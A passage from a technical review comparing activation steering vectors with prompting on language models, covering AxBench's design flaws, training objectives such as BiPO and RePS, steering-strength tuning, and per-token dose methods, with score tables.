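Better feature selection may still improve SAE steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy across several steering methods and tasks. SAEs often split one concept among several features. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including them in the selection.

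Better SAEs might help too, but it is hard to tell which SAEs are better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. The two that measure how selectively one can remove a concept by switching off features failed badly, because with 500 features switched off, SAEs scored worse on both the longer they trained. The other four were noisier than researchers had assumed. One of them, the closest of the six to steering, tests whether changing SAE features changes a fact the model predicts. Two SAEs' scores on it have to differ by about 0.075 before a single comparison means much. Chanin did not audit AxBench or any steering score, so the audit casts no doubt on the gap itself, but a researcher who picks an SAE by its SAEBench scores may not have picked the best one for steering.

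### Maths for training, everyday requests for testing

AxBench assigned each concept to a genre (text, code or maths). For training examples that contained the concept, it took the instructions from that genre. For a maths concept, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from sets such as GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The test instructions came from AlpacaEval for every concept. In later work on training objectives, Wu and colleagues found that steering scores differed significantly between the three genres. They suspected that the mismatch between training and test instructions hurts methods that need training. Prompting needs no training, so the mismatch would favour it.

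The examples without the concept put some methods at a further disadvantage. They were 70 per cent text, 15 per cent code and 15 per cent maths, whatever the concept's genre. For a maths concept, all 72 examples with the concept are maths, compared with about 11 of the 72 without it. A method that looks for the difference between the two sets, such as difference in means, will therefore find a direction that partly represents maths in general.

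Wu and colleagues drew all training instructions from the text pool when they moved on to the larger Gemma-3 models, but they kept the original data for Gemma-2. There is therefore no direct measurement of how much the mismatch contributed to AxBench's gap, but its contribution can be bounded. If prompting did equally well in every genre, a vector that matched it on the two thirds of concepts that concern ordinary text and scored 0 on the rest would average about 0.72 at layer 20 of the 9B model. ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 there and difference in means 0.32, so even in this extreme case the mismatch could not explain the whole gap. SAEs also scored far below prompting, and the mismatch can't have affected them, because an SAE feature picked by its label uses none of the training examples.

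### The description that the judge uses

AxBench gives prompting an advantage because the prompt is written from the same concept description that the judge scores against. A steering vector is derived without that description, from 72 responses that contain the concept but also have other things in common. If the concept is "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", the vector might steer the model toward worked solutions in general, while the prompt asks for terms related to roots.

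AxBench's detection results suggest that giving the prompting method a description of the concept has a modest effect on the gap for most concepts. Difference in means recognised concepts in new texts slightly better than GPT-4o-mini did with the description, so the examples evidently contain much of the information about the concept. This is an inference, and recognising a concept is easier than producing it, so the detection results don't settle the matter. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o-mini write the prompt from the 72 example responses without seeing the description. If prompting's score fell substantially, the description would account for part of the gap.

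In practice, a user who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can say so, so prompting's ability to use this information isn't a flaw in the benchmark. The advantage matters more for explaining why steering does worse, because part of the gap would then come from the information each method receives.

### Response length and the judge

Wu and colleagues later suspected that AxBench's limit of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, lowered prompting's scores. They prompted models from two Gemma families to include each of three concepts and varied the maximum response length. The steering score rose with length for almost every model, and the average score was highest at 768 tokens. They therefore used that limit for Gemma-3, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for Gemma-2.

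The 128-token limit probably made the gap look smaller than it would be with longer responses. This is uncertain because the experiment used only three concepts and varied the length for prompting but not for steering vectors. Longer responses would also give a steered model more room to work in the concept, but more chances to go off topic or repeat itself.

The judge may also favor longer answers. Wu and colleagues suggested this after finding that steering scored higher when they left the end-of-response token out of its training data. Models learn when to stop from that token. If the judge does favor longer answers, some of the rise in prompting's scores with length may reflect that preference and not better control. This matters less under the 128-token limit, which keeps every answer short.

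Judges also make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen list responses that clearly showed the effect of the feature but still scored 0 for the concept. In one, a "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth. In another, a "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. Such errors probably hurt vectors more than prompting, because a prompt contains the concept's name and the model tends to use it, while a vector often brings in related words.

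But correcting the judge would change few of these overall scores. Of the four failures that Jørgensen and Hansen list, three also got 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so their overall scores would stay at 0. Only the horse example's score would rise, from 0 to at least 1. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some responses more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but it gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another. Random variation is also too small to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated two of their steering experiments three times with different random seeds, the highest steering scores differed by at most 0.05.

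### The steering factor

AxBench's search over 14 steering factors per concept gives vectors an advantage over prompting, but the search is crude because each factor gets only five ratings, so chance can easily affect which one is chosen.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) confirms that SAE features need individual tuning. It found that the strength a feature needs depends partly on crowding, meaning how many other features in the SAE point in similar directions. The strongest correlation was about 0.55, so a researcher could use crowding to narrow the search for the right strength but not to skip it. On Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature could steer at all, but not how much strength the responsive features needed.

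Jørgensen and Hansen searched more thoroughly than AxBench did, testing 20 strengths and 20 instructions for each feature. They say AxBench used a single strength for all features, but it chose one for each concept, so choosing strengths individually can't explain why the newer scores are higher. The more thorough search doesn't seem to have made much difference either, since its results on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels were largely consistent with AxBench's.

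Tuning during training had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues later retrained the supervised steering vector, which had come last in AxBench, and multiplied it by a random factor between 2 and 20 at each training step. They chose this range so that the scaled vector would be about as large as the model's activations. They also tried 72 combinations of settings and kept those with the best steering score on three concepts, whereas AxBench had used the detection score.

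| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Supervised vector, retrained | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Supervised vector, AxBench | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Retraining moved the supervised vector from last place to well above ReFT-r1. It also brought the best vector closer to prompting at all four sites, which the changes to labels and features had not done. The average gap between prompting and the best vector fell from 0.35 to 0.24, so nearly a third of it came from how AxBench had trained and tuned its vectors. Most of the remaining gap is on the 9B model, where the retrained vector still trailed prompting by 0.39.

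The same work gave LoRA and LoReFT a choice of factors, which AxBench had not done. Their scores rose by 0.07 or 0.08 on the 2B model and fell by 0.03 to 0.05 on the 9B model. Other training settings also changed, so these differences can't be attributed to the factor alone. Even with a choice of factors, neither method matched prompting on the larger model.

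## The choice of training objective

The retrained supervised steering vector, which still trailed prompting, learned by imitating example responses that contain the concept. In their second 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues argue that imitation is the wrong objective and that steering falls short because its training neglects the human preferences that shaped the models being steered. Their proposed objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains a vector on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without.

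Instruction tuning often ends by training the model to favour the better of two responses, as ranked by people. Wu and colleagues assume that a vector steers such a model better if it is also trained on pairs. In AxBench, ReFT-r1, the supervised steering vector and the finetuning methods were trained by imitation. Wu and colleagues write that this was true of every steering method in the benchmark, but difference in means, linear probes and SAEs are not trained to produce responses, so their low scores need another explanation.

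It is also unclear whether pairs would help because they match the model's earlier training. In RePS, the preferred response is the one that contains the concept. One training example combines a question about what a fixed asset is in finance with the concept of biochemical compounds. The preferred response compares fixed assets to protein structures and enzymes, and the rejected one is an ordinary definition. Most people would choose the definition. Wu and colleagues describe steered behaviour as irregular and say that the unsteered model does not prefer it. RePS therefore contrasts two responses, as preference tuning does, but without using human preferences. If it beats imitation, the reason may have little to do with how developers tuned the model. A comparison on a base model, which has had no preference tuning, would help to settle this, but Wu and colleagues report results only for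 instruction-tuned models.

### Three objectives

For a given instruction, let y⁺ be a response with the concept and y⁻ a response without it. The model gives each token in a response a probability based on the tokens before it, and the response's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is always negative, and closer to 0 for more probable responses. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻ under the unsteered model, and s⁺ and s⁻ their log-probabilities under the steered model. Each objective is a loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the steering vector w while the model's weights stay fixed.

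The language-modelling objective uses only the response with the concept:

loss = −s⁺

At every position, the model receives the example response up to that point, regardless of what it would have written. Training adjusts w to make the example's next token more probable and does not use the ordinary response.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) because vectors computed from activations sometimes failed to change what a model wrote. Contrastive activation addition computes its vectors from activations at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions. In one question, someone who has found buried gold asks whether to keep it or tell the authorities. Cao and colleagues supplied the letter for keeping the gold as Llama 2 Chat's answer and added the wealth-seeking vector. The model still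 said it could not recommend claiming the gold. They concluded that the activation at the answer letter may be a poor guide to the behaviour, and trained vectors on complete responses instead.

BiPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for tuning a whole model on ranked pairs. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy, called the reference model. It rewards the model for raising the better response's probability, relative to the copy, by more than the worse one's. BiPO trains only a vector, so the unsteered model can serve as the reference:

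loss = −log σ(β[(s⁺ − a⁺) − (s⁻ − a⁻)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The term in square brackets is how much more the vector raises the log-probability of y⁺ than that of y⁻, and the loss falls as this difference grows. The constant β controls how far the steered model may depart from the reference, and Wu and colleagues set it to 0.1. At each training step, BiPO randomly adds or subtracts the vector. When it subtracts, the two responses swap roles, so the vector is trained to produce opposite behaviours when added and when subtracted.

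RePS keeps the pairs but no longer measures progress from the reference. For the case where the vector is added, the loss is

loss = −log σ((b/n⁺)s⁺ − (1/n⁻)s⁻), with b = max(a⁻ − a⁺, 1)

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. The weight b is large when the unsteered model finds the response with the concept much less probable than the ordinary one. The objective is not entirely free of a reference, since b comes from the unsteered model's probabilities, but b is a fixed weight for each pair and does not hold the steered model near its starting point.

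Dividing by length comes from *SimPO* (2024), a method for tuning whole models without a reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, and trains the model to score the better response above the worse one by a fixed margin (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025). RePS has no margin, and its weight b varies from pair to pair. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trains a steering vector on tutoring dialogues with an objective inspired by BiPO, and finds that longer tutor messages can contribute larger differences than shorter ones. At its trained strength, the vector pushed the model too strongly to keep writing when it should have stopped.

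RePS also has a separate term for removing the concept. The program deletes the positive part of each activation along w, and the ordinary response becomes the preferred one. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the log-probabilities after this deletion, the term is

loss = −log σ((b′/n⁻)r⁻ − (1/n⁺)r⁺), with b′ = max(a⁺ − a⁻, 1)

The unsteered model nearly always assigns a higher probability to the ordinary response, so b′ is usually 1. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. BiPO requires the reverse of w to represent an opposite behaviour, which many concepts lack. RePS only requires that removing the direction makes the concept less likely. Wu and colleagues also tried training without the removal term but dropped that version after comparing scores on a small development set.

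### The objectives on one pair of responses

Suppose the ordinary answer to the herb question has 20 tokens, and the answer that mentions the bridge has 25. Partway through training, the log-probabilities might look like this.

| | Ordinary answer | Answer with the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | −20 | −75 |
| Vector added | −30 | −50 |
| Direction deleted | −20 | −80 |

The vector raises the log-probability of the answer with the bridge by 25 and lowers that of the ordinary answer by 10. Under BiPO, the bracket is 25 + 10 = 35, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(3.5) ≈ 0.03. Under RePS, b = −20 + 75 = 55, and the loss for adding the vector is −log σ(55/25 × (−50) + 30/20) = −log σ(−108.5) ≈ 108.5. The next table compares the losses with and without the vector.

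| Loss | No vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 75 | 50 |
| BiPO | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| RePS, adding | 164 | 108.5 |
| RePS, deleting | 0.13 | 0.11 |

BiPO's loss is already small, even though the steered model still gives the ordinary answer a log-probability 20 higher than the answer with the bridge, which makes the ordinary answer nearly 500 million times as probable. The language modelling and RePS losses are still large.

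The example also suggests that RePS is closer to language modelling than its name implies. When the number inside σ is far below zero, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z, so the loss for adding the vector becomes

loss ≈ 2.2 × (−s⁺) + 0.05 × s⁻

A one-unit change in s⁺ then counts 44 times as much as a one-unit change in s⁻. For this pair, RePS mostly makes the response with the concept more probable, as language modelling does, but with extra weight on pairs where that response is unlikely under the unsteered model. This calculation uses the published formula, which computes b from total log-probabilities. If b were computed from per-token averages, it would be 2 here, and the ordinary answer would matter much more.

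### Scores on Gemma-2

Wu and colleagues trained rank-1 vectors with each objective on AxBench's four sets of 500 concepts. Preference objectives need two responses to the same instruction, and AxBench did not include such pairs. For each of the 72 training responses that contained a given concept, Wu and colleagues therefore had the model they were steering write an ordinary answer to the same instruction. The table gives average steering scores on AxBench's test.

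| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.192 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.650 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.720 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |

RePS beat language modelling at all four sites, by about 0.1 at the earlier layer of each model and 0.04 at the later one. At layer 10 of the 2B model, it also beat prompting. RePS cut the average gap to prompting from 0.24 to 0.17, half the 0.35 by which the best vector trailed prompting in AxBench. Most of the remaining gap came from the 9B model, where RePS trailed prompting by 0.18 at layer 20 and 0.45 at layer 31. On the larger Gemma-3 models, its advantage over language modelling was 0.04 or less.

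Repeated runs could differ by 0.05, and the gains at the later layers are no larger than that. Wu and colleagues also trained with a single random seed. But each figure averages results over 500 concepts, and all four differences favour RePS, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Some details of the set-up may have helped RePS a little. To choose three concepts for tuning, Wu and colleagues trained RePS vectors for ten random concepts and kept the three whose scores best tracked the average. They then ran the same search over settings for every objective. The best settings found for RePS used 18 passes through the data in batches of six, or 216 updates to the vector, while those for language modelling used 36 updates on the 2B model and 72 on the 9B model. Eighteen passes was the most the search allowed, so RePS might have gained from even longer training. With only three concepts,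 the search could also have missed better settings for either objective.

### Why BiPO scored so low

BiPO averaged 0.19, below the 0.24 that difference in means scored in AxBench without gradient descent. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO fails at drastic steering, such as making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks, because its loss encourages the steered model to stay close to the reference.

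The herb example shows how this could happen. Because BiPO measures progress from the unsteered model, it rewards an improvement of 35 in the same way whether the two responses started level or 55 apart. As the loss flattens, the gradient that updates the vector shrinks in proportion to σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the value of the bracket. The gradient's weight falls to about 6 per cent of its starting value at Δ = 35, and to below 1 per cent at Δ = 55, where the two responses would become equally probable. Both teams used the AdamW optimiser, which enlarges small gradients, so the real slowdown is probably milder.

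For the behaviours BiPO was designed for, the starting gap is probably much smaller. Cao and colleagues steered models towards or away from traits such as seeking power or wealth, using pairs in which both responses address the question. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) similarly used BiPO on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights to make responses seek or avoid a relationship with the user. An answer about fixed assets that dwells on enzymes is much further from what the model would normally write than these responses are.

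BiPO's low scores are weaker evidence for this account than they look, because its training also set the vector's strength differently. Wu and colleagues trained the language-modelling and RePS vectors at randomly chosen factors, but trained BiPO vectors at a fixed factor of 1. They say they chose BiPO's factors to optimise its performance, but the comparison still changes both the objective and the handling of the factor, and the factor matters a great deal.

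They also cite a 2025 report from Google DeepMind as evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models. The team steered Google's Gemini 1.5 models with BiPO vectors trained on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions into the prompt as worked examples raised it by only 4. On the second version, the vector raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but the examples in the prompt raised it to 95 per cent. Prompting overtook the vector because the newer models learned much better from examples, not because the vector's gain on this test had shrunk.

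Other results did get worse with the second version. The vectors no longer improved free-form answers, and an internal client switched from strongly preferring the steered model to strongly preferring one with a system prompt. The team also came to consider TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions low-quality, and found that ordinary DPO worked about as well as BiPO. The report is good evidence that better instruction-following can erase a vector's lead, but weak evidence about drastic steering, since choosing between two listed answers doesn't require unusual behavior.

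### Most of the rise came before the new objective

Retraining AxBench's supervised vector with the same language-modelling objective raised its score from 0.072 to 0.663 at layer 10 of the 2B model, and from 0.024 to 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model. These gains make up 86 per cent of the total rise to the RePS score on the 2B model and 88 per cent on the 9B model. A vector trained by imitation could not have improved this much if imitation were the main problem.

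AxBench trained the supervised vector w at a fixed strength, adding w itself to each activation h. At test time, its usual rule multiplied w by both the steering factor and the largest value of h · w. That rule suits vectors of length 1, but AxBench did not rescale the supervised vector, and a longer vector gives larger values of h · w. For example, if w has length 10 and the activations reach 30 along its direction, the largest value is 300, and even the smallest factor, 0.2, adds 60 times the trained vector. If AxBench applied its published rule unchanged, this would explain why the sample response was gibberish at every factor.

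Wu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by retraining the vector with random factors, a technique they call factor sampling. At test time they chose among the same factors and four larger ones, up to 50, so they mostly applied the vector at strengths used in training.

Sampling the factor also makes training easier. A vector has to become large compared with the activations before it has much effect. The optimiser changes each number in the vector by roughly the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 0.04 and 2,000 numbers, the vector's length can change by at most about 1.8 per step (0.04 × √2,000). At a factor of 10, the same update changes the push on the activation by up to about 18. Wu and colleagues' trained vectors were about 20 to 30 long before this scaling. Their steering scores also varied much less across combinations of training settings when they sampled factors.

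Factor sampling may not account for the whole rise, because Wu and colleagues also changed the way they chose training settings.

### Training the strength along with the direction

A later experiment more cleanly separates the choice of objective from how steering strength is chosen. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns the factor α during training, along with the steering direction. This removes the need to search over factors at test time, which normally requires generating and judging hundreds of responses for each vector.

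Training α and w together is unstable unless their sizes are compatible. Bao and colleagues analysed what happens as n, the number of entries in an activation, grows very large. The product αw should have entries about as large as those of the activation, and updates to α and to w should each have a noticeable effect on it. They found that the two learning rates have to be inversely proportional. They start the entries of w at around 1/√n and α at around √n, each multiplied by a constant. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, the entries of w would start at around 1/64 and α at around 64, so the entries of their product would start at around 1. They tune the constants and learning rates once for each layer and reuse them for every concept.

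Bao and colleagues then trained vectors with the language-modelling objective and with a preference objective based on SimPO, on the two Gemma-2 models and on Qwen2.5-32B. They also tested a version that steers only four prompt tokens and no response tokens. In the table, the sampled-factor scores for Gemma come from Wu and colleagues, and the preference scores are for their RePS vectors. The Qwen results cover 100 concepts rather than 500.

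| Strength | Objective | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled factor | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Sampled factor | Preference | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Trained factor | Language modelling | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Trained factor | Preference | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained factor, four prompt tokens | Language modelling | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
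| Trained factor, four prompt tokens | Preference | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | – | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

With sampled factors, the preference objective scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher than the language-modelling objective. With trained factors, the gap was 0.03 to 0.07, whether the vector changed every token or only four. Training the factor raised the language-modelling scores by 0.03 to 0.12, but it raised the preference scores by at most 0.04 and slightly lowered the one on the 9B model. So about half of the preference objective's apparent advantage came from being less sensitive to a poorly set strength. The other half, around 0.05, appeared on all three models and is probably real. It is small, though, compared with the 0.18 by which the best preference-trained vector in Wu and colleagues' comparison trailed prompting at layer 20 of the 9B model.

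### Similar directions

RePS vectors mostly point in similar directions to vectors trained with the language-modelling objective, which suggests that RePS does not correct a basic mistake in how vectors are learned. Wu and colleagues compared the two objectives' vectors for the same concept and found high cosine similarities, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The two kinds of vector also promoted similar output tokens, but the language-modelling vectors were better at detecting concepts in text. Wu and colleagues say that a deeper explanation is still needed for why RePS improves on language modelling.

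Two very similar vectors can still differ in how well they steer, since AxBench's predicted vectors showed that small errors in direction can weaken steering. The high similarity is consistent with the arithmetic of the herb example, where RePS mostly repeats the language-modelling objective with different weights on the training pairs.

The similarity may not hold for every behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make a model refuse or comply with requests. They compared difference in means with vectors trained by language modelling and by preference optimization, and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the sets of connections in the model that carried the vectors' effects overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and the set found for one vector could reproduce most of another's effect. So even where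 the objective changes a vector's direction considerably, it may barely change how the vector acts on the rest of the model.

### Later objectives and prompting

Researchers have continued to develop preference objectives, but not all of this work tests against prompting. *YaPO* (2026) trains sparse steering vectors, which use a small number of SAE features, to adapt Gemma-2-2B to particular cultures. It compares them with the unsteered model, contrastive activation addition, a sparse version of that method, and BiPO. This comparison can show whether its objective improves on BiPO, but not whether it narrows the gap to prompting.

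Bao and colleagues' scores are the most direct evidence on a later objective. Their best vector combines a preference objective with a trained factor and is applied to only four prompt tokens. It beat prompting by 0.11 on Gemma-2-2B but trailed it by 0.17 on Gemma-2-9B, where RePS had trailed by only slightly more at the same layer. On Qwen2.5-32B it led by 0.04, too little on 100 concepts to show which method is better. The choice of tokens mattered more than the objective on Qwen. With a trained factor, switching from language modelling to the preference objective added 0.06 to the score of a vector applied to every token, while restricting the preference-trained vector to four prompt tokens added 0.12.

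## The same push on every token, and how a prompt differs

Bao and colleagues got better scores from a vector that changed four prompt tokens than from one that changed every token. Most steering vectors change every token by the same amount, whether it is the word "bridge", a comma or part of the word "rosemary". A prompt affects tokens less evenly. Steering may therefore trail prompting because a vector pushes too hard on most tokens and not hard enough on a few. Below, "dose" means the size of the push to one token's activation.

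Steering at a fixed strength affects some inputs more than others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors derived from seven types of prompt. All seven shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type of prompt was clearly the best, although the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions.

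Differences in starting probability would produce some of this variation. If a push adds 3 to the log-odds of an answer, it raises a probability of 50 per cent to 95 per cent, but a probability of 0.1 per cent to only 2 per cent. Such a push can't lower the probability of the answer it favours, so the reversed effects need another explanation. The paper points to the directions themselves. Steering worked better when the activation differences in the training data were closely aligned, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated. If no single direction represents a behaviour, a better steering strength could prevent the vector from harming some inputs, but it would not make the vector a good one. Unreliability across inputs is therefore weak evidence that the steering strength is wrong.

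### What a prompt does to each token

Better evidence comes from measuring a prompt's effect in the same terms as a vector's, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did at Nokia Bell Labs. Suppose a system prompt has made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answer about herbs. A program can run the model over that finished answer twice, once with the system prompt in the input and once without it. Each token of the answer then has two activations at every layer, and the difference between them is the prompt's effect on that token:

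Δ = h(with the prompt) − h(without the prompt)

Prompting would amount to adding a steering vector at that layer if all these differences had the same direction and length, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that their lengths vary a great deal. They show this for Llama-3.2-3B with prompts that ask for sycophancy, and report similar patterns for other behaviours and models. The prompt acted most strongly at sentence boundaries and at what they call branching points, where a response can turn towards the behaviour or away from it. In one example, the user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial and asks the model to agree. Once the model has begun the phrase "wholeheartedly share your sentiments", the words already written probably settle most of what follows, so the prompt adds little.

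A prompt's effect also varies across layers. Heyman and Vandeputte isolated each layer's contribution by giving it the prompted activations from the layers below while hiding the steering prompt from its attention. Layers that added almost nothing except on the first few tokens of the question alternated with layers that acted on many tokens. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had found best for steering with a vector was the last layer with a large contribution or the one just above it. So a vector seems to work best around the layer where a prompt has already had most of its effect.

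### Predicting the dose from the activation

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that can vary its dose, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). For each token, it replaces the activation h as follows:

h → h + α · max(0, g · h + b) · w

As before, w is the steering vector and α sets the overall strength. The new vector g and number b determine how much steering each token gets, based on its activation h. A token gets none if g · h + b is negative.

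Suppose each activation has two numbers, with g = (1, −1), b = −1 and α = 1. A token that ends a sentence has activation (4, 1), so its dose is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. A token inside the word "rosemary" has activation (1, 2), which gives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so its dose is 0. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the first token's activation becomes (5.2, 2.6) and the second's doesn't change.

This design is plausible because a response token receives information from the system prompt only through attention. The amount it receives depends on dot products between a vector computed from the response token's activation and one computed from each prompt token. The dot product with g can stand in for that calculation.

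Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR on responses to a steering prompt. Where they had judges, they discarded responses that were incoherent or lacked the behaviour, so PSR could in principle outperform the prompt it learns from. They compared the language-modelling objective with activation matching, which minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces, at the steered layer and every layer above it. They tried both objectives with steering at one layer and at every layer, and repeated each experiment with a fixed dose. The fixed-dose experiments make it possible to separate the effect of varying the dose from the effect of copying a prompt.

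### Personality traits

The first test uses a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for steering models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte sampled ten answers to each of 20 questions per trait. Stronger steering produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so they adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the trait score, out of 100, at that level of coherence. Every steering method in the table except difference in means used activation matching.

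| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed dose, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying dose, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed dose, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying dose, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering at one layer, varying the dose added 9 to 25 points, but the method still did much worse than prompting. Steering at every layer closed the gap on all three models, and a fixed dose then did about as well as a varying one. The gain from varying the dose also depended on the objective. On Llama-3.1-8B at one layer, it was 25 points with activation matching and only 1 point with language modelling.

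A fixed dose probably does well at every layer because later layers change its effect. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far steered activations were from prompted ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. With a fixed dose at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the distance rose above 1 at that layer and then fell below 1 in later layers, which had partly turned the uniform push into an uneven one that resembled the prompt's. With a varying dose at every layer, the activations from layer 10 upwards were closer to the original prompt's than those from a reworded prompt for the same trait were.

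### Formatting instructions

IFEval is a set of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or using no commas. Heyman and Vandeputte tested one intervention per type of instruction and gave the model the request without the instruction. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction. Its results are for language modelling, which beat activation matching in most settings here.

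| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Fixed dose, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Varying dose, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Fixed dose, every layer | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Varying dose, every layer | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and varying dose, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

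The varying dose helped far more on this test than on personality traits, adding 44 to 53 points at one layer. Many formats depend on position, which may explain the difference. A title belongs at the start of a response and a closing phrase at the end, so a vector that pushes equally hard on every token suits them poorly. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because α stayed at 1 for every method, and a fixed dose might have scored higher with a search over strengths.

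Prompting kept a lead of 14 points on Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the four models. On the other three, the best steering method came close to prompting or beat it. Part of prompting's advantage comes from instructions that include a detail, such as the number of sections, which a single vector for "use several sections" can't specify. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types of instruction with such details, PSR at every layer led prompting by 5 to 11 points on three models, but prompting still led on Gemma-2-9B, by 85.4 to 78.7. They also found that activation matching barely reduced its error on several types of instruction, which they attribute to the limits of a single direction.

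The last row of the table shows that prompting combined with steering beat prompting alone on all four models, by 7 to 24 points. Coherence fell most on Mistral-7B, from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### Scores on AxBench

On AxBench, Heyman and Vandeputte tested all eight combinations of objective, dose and layers at layer 20 of each Gemma-2 model. The prompting scores are those AxBench reported.

| Objective | Dose | Layers steered | 2B | 9B |
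|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Fixed | One | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Language modelling | Varying | One | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Activation matching | Fixed | One | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Activation matching | Varying | One | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Language modelling | Fixed | Every | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Language modelling | Varying | Every | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Activation matching | Fixed | Every | 0.783 | 1.053 |
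| Activation matching | Varying | Every | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | – | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the 9B model, where steering had trailed furthest, a varying dose changed the score by only −0.003 to 0.07 when the other two choices were held constant. Activation matching added 0.23 to 0.30, and steering every layer added 0.12 to 0.22. The uniform push therefore explains only a small part of the gap on this model.

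The gain from activation matching is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Heyman and Vandeputte scored 0.633 with language modelling at a fixed dose, but Wu and colleagues had already reached 0.788 with the same objective at the same layer by sampling the steering factor during training. Activation matching scored 0.903, which is about 0.12 above that stronger baseline and nearly the same as RePS (0.892) and Bao and colleagues' best vector (0.905). These three quite different ways of training a vector for one layer scored within 0.02 of each other, and prompting was still about 0.17 ahead.

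On the 2B model, activation matching at one layer lowered the score. One possible reason is that the prompt worked poorly there, since the judge gave the prompted responses an average of only 0.72 out of 2 for the concept. Another is that layer 20 is near the top of the 2B model's 26 layers but about halfway up the 9B model's 42, and a push near the top has few layers left to act through. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

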